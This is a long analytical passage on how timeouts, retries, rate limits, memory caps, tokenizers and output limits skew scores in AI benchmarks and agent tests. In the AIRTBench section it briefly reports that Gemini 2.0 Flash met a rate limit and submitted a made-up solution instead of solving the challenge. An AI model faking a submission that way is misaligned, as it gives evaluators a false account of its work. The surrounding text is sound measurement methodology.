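The direct way to estimate a_e, the unknown accuracy on errored items, is to run those items again. Sharma and colleagues did this for Puzzling-Bench, which allowed 600 seconds per call. When they recovered 12 of Kimi K3's errored puzzles, its accuracy on completed puzzles fell from 65.0% to 62.9%. Recovering 26 of Grok 4.7's puzzles lowered its accuracy from 55.0% to 50.6%.

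These percentages and the counts of puzzles still missing imply that Kimi K3 solved 3 of its 12 recovered puzzles (25%) and Grok 4.7 solved 4 of its 26 (about 15%). The samples are tiny, but both rates are less than half of the model's accuracy on the other puzzles, so in this test scoring the errors as wrong would have been closer to the truth than excluding them.

The published scores still exclude 26 puzzles for Kimi K3 and 20 for Grok 4.7. Kimi K3 ranks just above GPT-5.6 Sol, with 60.7% against 60.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol has no errored puzzles. Kimi K3 would have to solve 14 of its 26 missing puzzles to match GPT-5.6 Sol. At the 25% rate from the re-run, it would solve six or seven and finish about three points behind. It might solve even fewer, because the puzzles that failed again may well be harder than those that completed. With only 255 puzzles, a three-point difference could easily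 be noise, but Kimi K3 probably ranks higher only because its missing puzzles are excluded.

### Why errors fall on hard items

Sharma and colleagues attribute the result to models timing out on the puzzles that are hardest for them. A model tends to write more when it is stuck, and a longer reply takes longer to produce, so it is more likely to exceed a time limit or be cut off by a dropped connection. Long replies also use more of any limit on tokens per minute.

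In tests of agents, hard tasks involve more requests as well. If each request has a probability q of failing after all retries, and one such failure ends the task, then a task with n requests fails for this reason with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1%, a task of 10 requests has a 1% chance of being lost and a task of 100 requests has a 9.5% chance.

*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much the number of requests can vary between runs. Agents tried to break into AI systems in 70 security challenges. Successful runs averaged 19 conversation turns and unsuccessful ones 186, partly because an agent had to continue until it found the solution or reached 100 steps. Still, with the same small failure rate per request, an unsuccessful run would have had about ten times as many failed requests as a successful one. Time limits on whole tasks add to this effect.

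Only some types of failure are more common on hard items. Timeouts often depend heavily on the question, whereas requests rejected because of a rate limit on requests have little to do with it. The same total number of errors can therefore bias two models' scores quite differently, so evaluators should count each type of failure separately.

### Two unusual policies

*QuickScope* (Lundy, Raman and Leyton-Brown, 2026) counts timeouts, failed generations and unreadable replies as correct. This would be wrong for an ordinary ranking, but it suits the software's purpose, which is to find question templates that a model reliably gets wrong. The software works with benchmarks that generate fresh questions from templates, and it sends more questions to templates with high error rates. If timeouts counted as wrong answers, the search would use its budget on templates that merely time out.

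In the notation above, this policy gives a score of (1 − e) · a_c + e, which is too high by e · (1 − a_e). The earlier example would score 81.6%, or 5.6 points above its true score. This is acceptable for a search meant to avoid false alarms, because failures can only make a template look easier than it is.

The policy would matter a great deal if someone used the same scores to rank models. Timeouts were rare in the QuickScope experiments, at 0.35% or less, but unreadable replies made up 9.3% of GPT-5 mini's replies and 5.2% of GPT-5.4 nano's on a set of grid puzzles. GPT-5 mini would gain about four more unearned percentage points than GPT-5.4 nano because it more often left out the box that should contain the answer.

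The search may also miss a real weakness by passing over templates so difficult that the model often fails to produce a readable answer. Lundy and colleagues count unreadable replies as correct so that the search avoids templates that produce many of them. The ten hardest grid templates it found for GPT-5.4 nano had an average error rate above 99%, so fewer than 1% of the replies to these templates can have been unreadable, compared with 5.2% overall.

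AIRTBench treats rate limits as part of the task. Dawson and colleagues argue that a human attacker also has to work within a limited number of queries, so an agent should plan around rate limits too. The limits they analysed came from the challenge platform, Crucible, and applied when an agent sent too many queries to the system it was attacking. Their argument doesn't cover 429s from the companies serving the models, so it isn't a reason to count every 429 against the model.

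An agent can see a rate limit in its environment and respond to it. Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed one and submitted a made-up solution containing the words "IWillNeverAttemptThisChallengeAgainWithThisRateLimit". But if the model's own provider refuses a request, the model doesn't run, so it can't slow down or choose another approach. Scoring that refusal as a failure, as Epoch AI did in its comparison of providers, measures the service.

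Dawson and colleagues also conclude that advanced models adapt well to rate limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit limits in 38.1% of its attempts and still solved 34.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B hit them in 2.1% and solved none. But an agent that sends few queries will rarely hit a limit, whether or not it could adapt to one, so these figures may mostly reflect how active each agent was. Testing the same agents with and without the limits would show how well they adapt.

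### Retrying a reply that did arrive

Resending a request after a dropped connection or a 429 doesn't normally give the model an unfair second chance, because the harness received no answer and the failure had nothing to do with what the model wrote. But retrying after an unparseable reply gives the model another attempt at an item on which it has already failed to give an answer in the required form.

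Let f be the probability that a reply is unparseable, and c the accuracy of the replies that the harness can parse. With one attempt, the expected score is (1 − f) · c. With up to k retries, all attempts fail to parse with probability f^(k+1), so the score rises to

(1 − f^(k+1)) · c

If 10% of requests fail (f) and the model answers 80% of completed requests correctly (c), retrying each failed request once raises the score from 72.0% to 79.2%, even though the model is no better at answering the questions.

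Retries raise scores much more for models that format their answers badly. A second model with the same accuracy on parsed replies but only 1% unparseable replies would rise from 79.2% to just under 80%. The two models are 7.2 points apart without retries and 0.8 points apart with one retry each. The 0.8-point gap is the better measure of problem-solving, because the 7.2-point gap also reflects how reliably the models follow instructions. Giving retries to only one model is hard to justify for either purpose, but it can happen unintentionally if only one adapter retries unparseable replies.

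The formula assumes that each new reply is independent and that c stays the same. At temperature 0, a model may repeat nearly the same badly formatted reply, so the gain would be smaller. The gain also shrinks if unparseable replies are more common on hard questions, because the retries will mostly go to questions where the model is less accurate.

A timeout can be caused by the server, like a network fault, or by the model, like a badly formatted reply. If the harness sends a timed-out item three times and accepts the first reply short enough to finish, the model gets extra chances to find a quick solution. Kimi K3's and Grok 4.7's results on the recovered puzzles may therefore be slightly too high.

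If a reply has no line beginning with "ANSWER:", Puzzling-Bench makes a second call that shows the model the end of its own output and asks it to commit to one answer in at most 100 tokens. If this fails, the harness takes the last non-empty line and flags the item. This is fairer than a complete retry because the model mainly has to state what it has already worked out. But the adapter couldn't enforce the token limit here either, so a model could have used the second call to think about the puzzle again. The saved data show which items went through this step, so a reader can check how much it added to each model's score.

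## Time limits, latency and computing resources in agent tests

Many agent tests set a wall-clock limit, a maximum time for the whole task that includes every delay, even retries that succeed. The same agent therefore gets less done on a slow server than on a fast one.

### How serving speed becomes score

At each step, an agent waits for the model's reply and then for its tools. If B is the time limit, m the average time the model takes to reply and u the average time the tools take, the agent completes about

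N = B / (m + u)

steps before its time runs out.

Suppose two providers serve the same model in a test with a 30-minute limit. The model writes 600 tokens per step, and its tools take six seconds.

| | Fast provider | Slow provider |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed | 100 tokens per second | 25 tokens per second |
| Model time per step | 6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Tool time per step | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
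| Steps in 30 minutes | 150 | 60 |

Suppose also that the test has 100 tasks. The model can solve 50 of them within 60 steps and another 25 in 61 to 150 steps. It scores 75% through the fast provider and 50% through the slow one.

Under a time limit, slow serving does the most harm to agents that spend most of their time waiting for the model. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents long engineering tasks and varied the time limit. At the shorter limits, the median run by a GPT model spent 93–99% of its time in model calls, compared with 32–73% for the Claude models. If model calls took twice as long, an agent that spends 95% of its time in them would complete about 51% as many steps in the same time, while one that spends 50% would complete about 67%.

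The evaluator's set-up can also use up the time allowed for a task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports from its Terminal-Bench 2 logs that slow replies, timeouts and retries left less time for the tasks. Running several tasks on one machine also divided its network bandwidth, which slowed the software downloads that nearly every task needs. Anthropic's remark that pass rates vary with the time of day would fit this mechanism, but it is anecdotal.

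A slow scaffold has the same effect as a slow server. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and the benchmark's own Terminus-2. With the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When the limits were 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of Codex's apparent advantage came from its speed.

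Timeouts made up more than half of all failed runs in this study, with the share ranging from 18% in Google's Gemini CLI to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each scaffold ran a different set of models, so the scaffolds alone may not explain this difference. Buchanan and colleagues had also excluded about 27% of the original runs because of infrastructure errors.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat unfinished work. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left when time runs out, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of the timed-out runs they analysed had passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data science agents, marks a late run as a timeout even if the agent has already produced a file to submit.

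### Timeouts in the DAR study

*DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer legal and policy questions better when they can search the rules with tools. The questions covered US taxes, immigration appeals and airline baggage fees. The study included six open models from the Qwen and Kimi families and three closed models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and timeouts, unreadable replies and scaffold crashes all counted as wrong answers.

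| Scaffold | Models | All errors | Timeouts | Unreadable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | Open | 3.6% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Terminus-2 | Closed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Codex | Open | 11.8% | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Codex | Closed | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Terminus-KIRA | Open | 27.8% | 24.9% | 2.7% |
| Terminus-KIRA | Closed | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| All three | Open | 12.1% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| All three | Closed | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

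Errors at these rates can create a large gap between equally good models. Suppose that, without errors, an open and a closed model would each solve half of all tasks, including half of those now lost to errors. With errors, the open model would score 48.2% and the closed model 50.0% in Terminus-2, but 36.1% and 49.2% in Terminus-KIRA. The scaffold and the ten-minute limit would widen the closed model's lead from about 2 points to 13. The real effect is probably smaller, because timeouts tend to occur on hard tasks.

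Dou and colleagues give two explanations for the open models' poor results. In the main text, they say weaker models lack the judgement to use the tools well, but in the appendix they attribute most of the errors to the time limit and the models' latency. They don't report how fast each model ran. The open models ran on vLLM, a program for serving models on one's own hardware, or through OpenRouter. The two GPT models ran with reasoning switched off, which would have made them faster.

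Timeouts probably explain only part of the open models' losses. On the tax calculations, Qwen3.5-35B scored 34% when it received all the rules in one prompt and 11% in Terminus-KIRA. If it lost 27.8% of its runs to errors, the average for open models, and would have solved 34% of those runs, errors account for about 9 points of the 23-point drop. In Terminus-2, where errors were rare, every open model still scored below 4% on the baggage questions. Some open models also wrote far more than the closed ones. Qwen3.5-122B averaged about 401,000 tokens per run in Terminus-2, roughly four times as many as the closed models, so it would have been slow even on a fast server.

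The scaffold does not always hurt open models. Qwen3.5-397B scored 77% on the tax calculations in Terminus-KIRA, up from 53%, and beat all three closed models. Rerunning the timed-out tasks with a longer limit and recording generation speed would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the servers.

### Memory and processing power

An agent can also fail because it runs out of memory. Agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment that shares a machine with other containers. The software that runs containers has two separate settings for resources such as memory. The guaranteed allocation is the amount it reserves for the container, and the kill threshold is the amount at which it shuts the container down.

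Anthropic noticed a problem when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Its system used the benchmark's recommended resources as both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard used a service that let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

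Anthropic then ran the experiment behind the six-point difference mentioned earlier. It used six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts (1×) to no cap at all, and published error rates for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | |
| 3× | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

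Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

Up to 3×, the extra resources mainly made the test more reliable. Fewer containers crashed, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Above 3×, the extra resources also changed what the test measured, because agents could now use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. Errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes cannot account for the whole gain.

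In one task, `bn-fit-modify`, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data science packages, which works with generous memory but crashes the container under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which works in both cases. A tight limit therefore favours models that happen to start with the second approach.

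Other Claude models showed the same pattern to varying degrees, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies. It also tried up to five times the standard memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. The score rose by only 1.54 points, probably because these tasks need less memory.

Gupta and colleagues provide evidence from more companies. They ran 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2 with and without its time and memory limits. They describe the gain from removing the limits as roughly 5–10 points, but individual models gained between 0.7 and 11.9. The table shows six of the models.

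| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Without limits, Opus 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.2 overtakes GPT-5.2-codex. Each score has a margin of error of about four points or more, so either change of order could be due to chance. The experiment also removed both limits at once, so it can't show which mattered more.

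### Setting the limits

Time and resource limits must first make every task possible. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised version 2.0, it found eight tasks in which at least one valid approach could not finish reliably with the resources provided. The remedy, which Buchanan and colleagues describe as a feasibility floor, is generally to provide at least 1.5 times the resources that the reference solution and the grading code need. This rule is easy to apply, but an agent may need much more than the reference solution, because the solution's author already knew the answer.

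Anthropic advises giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a higher threshold at which the task is killed, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the recommended resources met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors.

A weakness of the rule is that "within noise" depends on how many runs the evaluator makes. With few runs, even a large effect can pass as noise. Scores in Anthropic's moderate range of settings still differed by almost two points, so a small real effect may have gone undetected. Evaluators would do better to decide in advance what difference is acceptable, such as one point, and then make enough runs to rule out a larger one. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their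 configurations.

Terminal-Bench says it followed Anthropic's method for version 4.0, but it applied the method differently. It ran the tasks with a large surplus of time, memory and processing power, then chose settings that would not lower the scores. On Anthropic's own results, the two approaches would lead to different limits, because a threshold of 3× gives about the same score as 1× but almost four points less than no cap. Anthropic's rule keeps some pressure on the agent to use resources economically, while Terminal-Bench's approach removes most of it, which suits a comparison of what models can solve.

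Under version 4.0's flat eight-hour limit, frontier models rarely or never time out, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. Its timeouts may therefore result more from how much it writes than from slow servers.

Every entrant needs the same limits, whatever they are. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an entry in which OpenBlock Labs gave its agent, OB-1, 30 minutes for every task. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, and the change lengthened the limit on 75 tasks and shortened it on three. Terminal-Bench withdrew the score, and OB-1 returned to first place after the company resubmitted it with the correct limits.

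### Speed and economy as abilities

Generous limits can hide an agent's weaknesses. Terminal-Bench (2026) also released a set of challenges with no limits on time or resources, and reports that agents ran full test suites that took well over 20 minutes when a few targeted tests would have been enough, which would keep a user waiting unnecessarily. TML-Bench sets limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes because producing a quick first solution and improving it over time are different abilities.

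Some tasks can only be tested with a clock running. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone on timed tasks, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. When the time the model took to write counted, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved none of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 8.1%. When every action took one simulated second, GPT-5 solved 34.4% and Sonnet 4 26.7%, so GPT-5 was better at working out what to do but too slow to do it in time.

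*Gaia2* pauses its simulated clock during each request and then advances it by the generation time, so that outages and rate limits do not affect the result. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software behind the benchmark, argues that speed is a property of the model and server failures are not. However, speed also depends on the provider. A model that thinks at length will be slower than a concise one on the same hardware, but the same model can be several times faster at one provider than at another, so measured generation time describes a model at a particular provider.

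The way a model uses its time is easier to attribute to the model itself. Cole and colleagues ran six models at fractions of the full limit, which was 4–18 hours depending on the task. The scores of the top four were:

| Model | 1/128 of the limit | 1/8 | 1/4 | Full limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9% | 22.1% | 34.1% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1% | 27.6% | 32.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3% | 14.4% | 21.4% | 41.6% |
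| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7% | 26.6% | 32.1% | 41.2% |

GPT-6 Astra leads when the time limit is short, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads when it is long. At one-eighth of the full limit, only 2% of Fable's runs were still going when time ran out, compared with 27% of Astra's, so being cut off doesn't explain why Fable trails there. Fable stops by itself after using 82–88% of whatever time it has.

A time limit can affect an agent's score even if the agent finishes before reaching the limit. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 an aircraft design task and told it that it had 4 or 8 hours. It scored 14.3 points higher when told it had 8 hours, although 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within 4 hours. Opus reads the deadline early and plans its work around it. But GLM-5.3 worked for about the same time and scored the same whether its limit was 8 or 16 hours.

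Evaluators can estimate how much a time limit matters without new runs by rescoring finished ones as if the limit had been shorter. *AlphaDiana* (2026) does this, counting any answer that arrived after the shorter limit as a failure. *CheckerBench* (2026) does the same at limits of 10 to 50 minutes. Rescoring shows how many successes came late, but not how the agent would have worked if it had known about the shorter limit. For models that plan around the deadline, the evaluator has to rerun the test with the shorter limit.

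Evaluators can also choose which time counts towards the limit. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, has a working limit that excludes failed requests, waits before retries and time spent queuing for a connection, according to UK AISI's *setting limits*. This stops rate limits from using up the agent's time, but slow replies that succeed still count in full. Limiting tokens instead of time would remove the effect of server speed, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that token counts are not comparable across models. It recommends reporting the cost of each success in dollars and the success rate at a range of deadlines on stated hardware. Evaluators who reach a closed model through its maker's API usually can't find out what hardware it runs on, so their deadline results apply to the model as served through that API.

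## Token counts, output limits and context windows

A token limit allows the same number of tokens on fast and slow servers, but it lets some models write more text than others because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If an evaluator limits every reply to 4,096 tokens, a model whose tokens average four characters can write about 16,400 characters, and one whose tokens average three can write about 12,300.

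### How much tokenizers differ

*How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured the average number of characters per token for ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest averages differed by about 20–50% on most kinds, including essays, code and web pages, and by 100% on digits and emoji. Even with the same tokenizer, tokens averaged about 25% more characters in essays than in technical papers, so the common rule of four characters per token is only a rough guide.

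A company can also change its tokenizer between versions of a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic said the same input would take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. The programmer Simon Willison found that a long system prompt took 7,335 tokens instead of 5,039, or 1.46 times as many. According to Anthropic's documentation, a million tokens now hold about 2.5 million characters, so a limit of 4,096 tokens allows about 10,200 characters. An evaluator who sets the same token limit for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 may therefore allow the newer model a quarter less text.

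For *Stop comparing price per million tokens*, Bianconi sent identical inputs to three companies' official token-counting services. The table shows the counts relative to GPT-5.4's.

| Model | Plain text | YAML | JSON | Tool definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.57 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.65 |

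Bianconi's company sells software for tracking these costs, but anyone can repeat the test. The plain text was the *Iliad*. YAML and JSON are formats for structured data. The gap is widest for tool definitions, probably because each provider rewrites them in its own format and adds instructions before passing them to the model.

Token counts also vary by language. A Russian sample on a University of New Mexico teaching page takes 28 tokens for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. Evaluators who run multilingual benchmarks can measure such differences with *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), a toolkit that covers 24 tokenizers and 15 languages.

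### What uses up a limit

The output limit caps the reply, while the context window caps the prompt and reply together. The prompt includes the system prompt, tool definitions, earlier conversation and the markers that the chat template inserts. If a server has a context window of 4,096 tokens and the prompt takes up 3,900, the model has 196 tokens left for its reply, even if the evaluator set a higher output limit.

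OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs count hidden reasoning as output, so a model can use up a seemingly generous limit before it writes even a one-letter answer. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a drawing at its maximum effort setting, the model used all 128,000 tokens on reasoning and returned no image, although it had produced the drawing at lower effort.

Each reply comes with a finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped writing. Its name and values depend on the API:

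| API | Reply is complete | Reply reached the output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat Completions | `finish_reason: "stop"` | `finish_reason: "length"` |
| OpenAI Responses | `status: "completed"` | `status: "incomplete"`, with the reason `max_output_tokens` |
| Anthropic Messages | `stop_reason: "end_turn"` | `stop_reason: "max_tokens"` |
| Google Gemini | `finishReason: "STOP"` | `finishReason: "MAX_TOKENS"` |

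An adapter has to translate these values correctly, and the harness has to save them. Otherwise a reply cut off by a limit looks like a wrong or badly formatted answer.

Some providers enforce a lower output limit than they advertise. If the harness requested up to 32,000 tokens and many replies stop at exactly 8,192 with the finish reason "length", the provider has probably set its own limit. A faulty server may report "stop" instead, but the evaluator can still detect the limit if many replies have the same length and end mid-sentence.

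When a prompt doesn't fit in the context window, a server may return an error, return an empty reply, or drop part of the prompt and have the model answer the rest. Dropped text is hard to spot because the answer looks normal even though the model never received some of the evidence or instructions. OpenAI's Responses API drops earlier messages only if the request sets `truncation` to "auto", but other servers may do so by default. To detect missing text, evaluators can compare the provider's count of input tokens with their own, or put a code word at the start of a very long prompt and ask the model to repeat it.

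### Equal limits, unequal tests

In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) studied how to send each question to the cheapest model that can answer it. They ran four sizes of Google's open model Gemma 4 with thinking switched off. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they allowed 256 tokens per reply, and 65% of replies reached the limit. On MedQA, a medical test, they allowed 512 tokens, and the limit cut off 57% of replies.

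The software that looked for an answer letter failed on only 5.4% of MMLU replies from the largest model and 12.4% from the smallest, so on average at least 56 of every 65 truncated replies must have included a letter it could read. This is presumably because the models often gave their answer first and explained it afterwards. A model that reasons before answering would have lost far more answers to truncation.

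How much truncation lowers a score therefore also depends on the scoring method. Graded on its answer letters, the largest model got 82.1% of MMLU questions right. Garg and Sagtani also had a language model judge the full replies, and only 58.3% received top marks. Top marks required a complete answer, which a truncated reply is unlikely to contain. But truncation can't fully explain the gap, because on MedQA the same model scored higher with the judge (88.8%) than on answer letters (83.3%).

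Accuracy by letter excludes unreadable replies. Counting them as wrong would lower the largest model's MMLU score to 77.7% and the smallest model's from 53.2% to 46.6%. The smallest model's score drops further, perhaps because its replies are longer. It used 50–65% more tokens than the largest model on the study's programming tasks.

A smaller problem was that about 50 conversations per model did not fit in the 4,096-token context window. The study scored the resulting empty replies as zero.

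Even a very high limit can affect models unequally. In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave five open models up to 120,000 output tokens. On chess puzzles, three never reached the limit, while Gemma 4 often did. The table shows Gemma 4's results on 200 chess puzzles and 200 mathematics problems, with and without a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning.

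| Test of Gemma 4 | Correct | Out of tokens | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, plain prompt | 67 | 49 | 84 |
| Chess, step-by-step prompt | 62 | 97 | 41 |
| Mathematics, plain prompt | 181 | 11 | 8 |
| Mathematics, step-by-step prompt | 163 | 29 | 8 |

With the step-by-step prompt, 97 of Gemma 4's 138 failures in chess (70%) came from the output limit. In mathematics, the model solved 18 fewer problems with the same kind of prompt, but it also ran out of tokens on 18 more, and the number of finished wrong answers stayed the same. The prompt apparently made the replies longer without making the finished answers less accurate.

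Leins and colleagues count these failures as a limitation of the model, which is reasonable with a limit of 120,000 tokens. The prompt describes the chess puzzles as checkmates in one move, so some of the longest replies may have been repeating the same reasoning and would never have ended. But the ranking is uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 101 puzzles with its step-by-step prompt. Gemma 4 would match that if it solved 39 (40%) of the 97 it didn't finish, and it solved 60% of those it did finish. Running the 97 again with twice the limit would show how many were close to an answer.

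The limit may also have affected the study's main result, that the benefit of calling a model several times depends heavily on the model. One method generates three answers and picks the best, and it continues even if one is empty. Gemma 4 gained 12 points from this method in chess, more than any other model. Part of the gain probably came from having three chances to finish within the limit.

In agent tests, a truncated reply can end a long task. After Terminal-Bench extended its time limits for version 4.0, most of the remaining errors were refusals and replies that exceeded the output limit. Terminal-Bench says that Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble staying within its limit. Terminal-Bench had not enabled the setting that allows Sonnet 5 up to 128,000 output tokens, and says that doing so might have helped. It doesn't report how many tasks failed because of the limit, so readers can't tell how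 much higher the score might have been.

Garg and Sagtani recommend setting limits so that fewer than 5% of replies are truncated. Evaluators should check this for each model separately, since an average can hide one model whose replies are constantly truncated. Even 5% is too high for a close contest, because it could lower a model's score by up to five points. Evaluators comparing capability should normally give each model the highest limit it supports, report how often each one still reached its limit, and treat the extra tokens as a cost.

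### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025, researchers argued over whether output limits had produced a well-known result about reasoning. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The most disputed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

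Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles became harder still, the models also used fewer reasoning tokens. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that the models' reasoning had a fundamental limit.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had confused reasoning with the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves needs roughly 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens:

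| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, which is too few for the 13-disk answer but easily enough for the eight-disk one. In his first version, Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list again at every step, which would exhaust the limit at about seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapses well before the limit and argues that the models themselves cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

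Shojaee and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, where they removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and checked where the answers first went wrong. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. With ten, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. These mistakes occurred long before the answers could run out of tokens, and stopping early would leave an answer incomplete without introducing a wrong move. This is the best evidence in the dispute, and it counts against Lawsen's explanation for the smaller puzzles.

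Two later studies also found failures that output limits don't explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested up to eight disks with a 30,000-token limit and concluded that the limit was not the main cause. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so no single reply had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, though they ran only ten trials for each size.

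Lawsen also asked four models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This shows how much the form of the answer matters, but not that the models can carry out all 32,767 moves, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model can write from memory. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models they tested still failed at about the same point.

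What the failures say about reasoning is less clear. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of T tokens completely right with probability

p^T

If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, its chance of getting the whole 2,550-token answer to the eight-disk puzzle right is 77% when p is 99.99%, but only 8% when p is 99.9%. A small rate of slips could therefore look like a sudden collapse even in a model that knows the method. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed at eight disks when run at temperature 0. This rules out random sampling as the cause, but not slips, which a model can also make at temperature 0.

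The original test also mistakenly counted unsolvable cases of another puzzle as failures. In this puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat under certain rules. Lawsen noticed that it has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases, but replied that the models they tested already failed with three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

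Evaluators could settle much of such a dispute by saving each reply's finish reason and the position of its first wrong move. If the output limit caused the failure, the moves will be correct until the reply breaks off, and the finish reason will be "length". If the model abbreviated its answer, the moves will be correct but incomplete, and the finish reason will be "stop". A wrong move early in the list is the model's error.

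### Counting tokens and costs

Many evaluations also report how many tokens each model used, as a measure of efficiency or cost. The provider's count is the best basis for calculating a bill, but a local estimate can match it if the evaluator has the right tokenizer. The software company Playcode sent long and short prompts to three GPT models and subtracted the short prompts' token counts from the long ones', which cancelled out the fixed tokens that surround each request. The differences in its local counts exactly matched those in the reported counts.

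Rules of thumb for estimating token counts can be far off. For current Claude models, at 2.5 characters per token, dividing the number of characters by four underestimates the token count by 37.5%. Local tokenizers can't count reasoning that the provider hides, so the evaluator has to rely on the provider's figure for those tokens.

Provider token counts are misleading for comparing how much models write, because they also depend on each model's tokenizer. Comparing character counts is better, as is counting all the visible text with one tokenizer.

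APIs also divide the total differently. When an agent resends a long conversation, the provider can reuse its earlier processing of the text and charge less for these cached tokens. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, while Anthropic counts them separately. A harness that reads only each API's input field may therefore record millions of tokens for a GPT agent and very few for a Claude agent that processed just as much text. Similarly, OpenAI includes reasoning tokens in its output count, while Google's Gemini API reports them separately.

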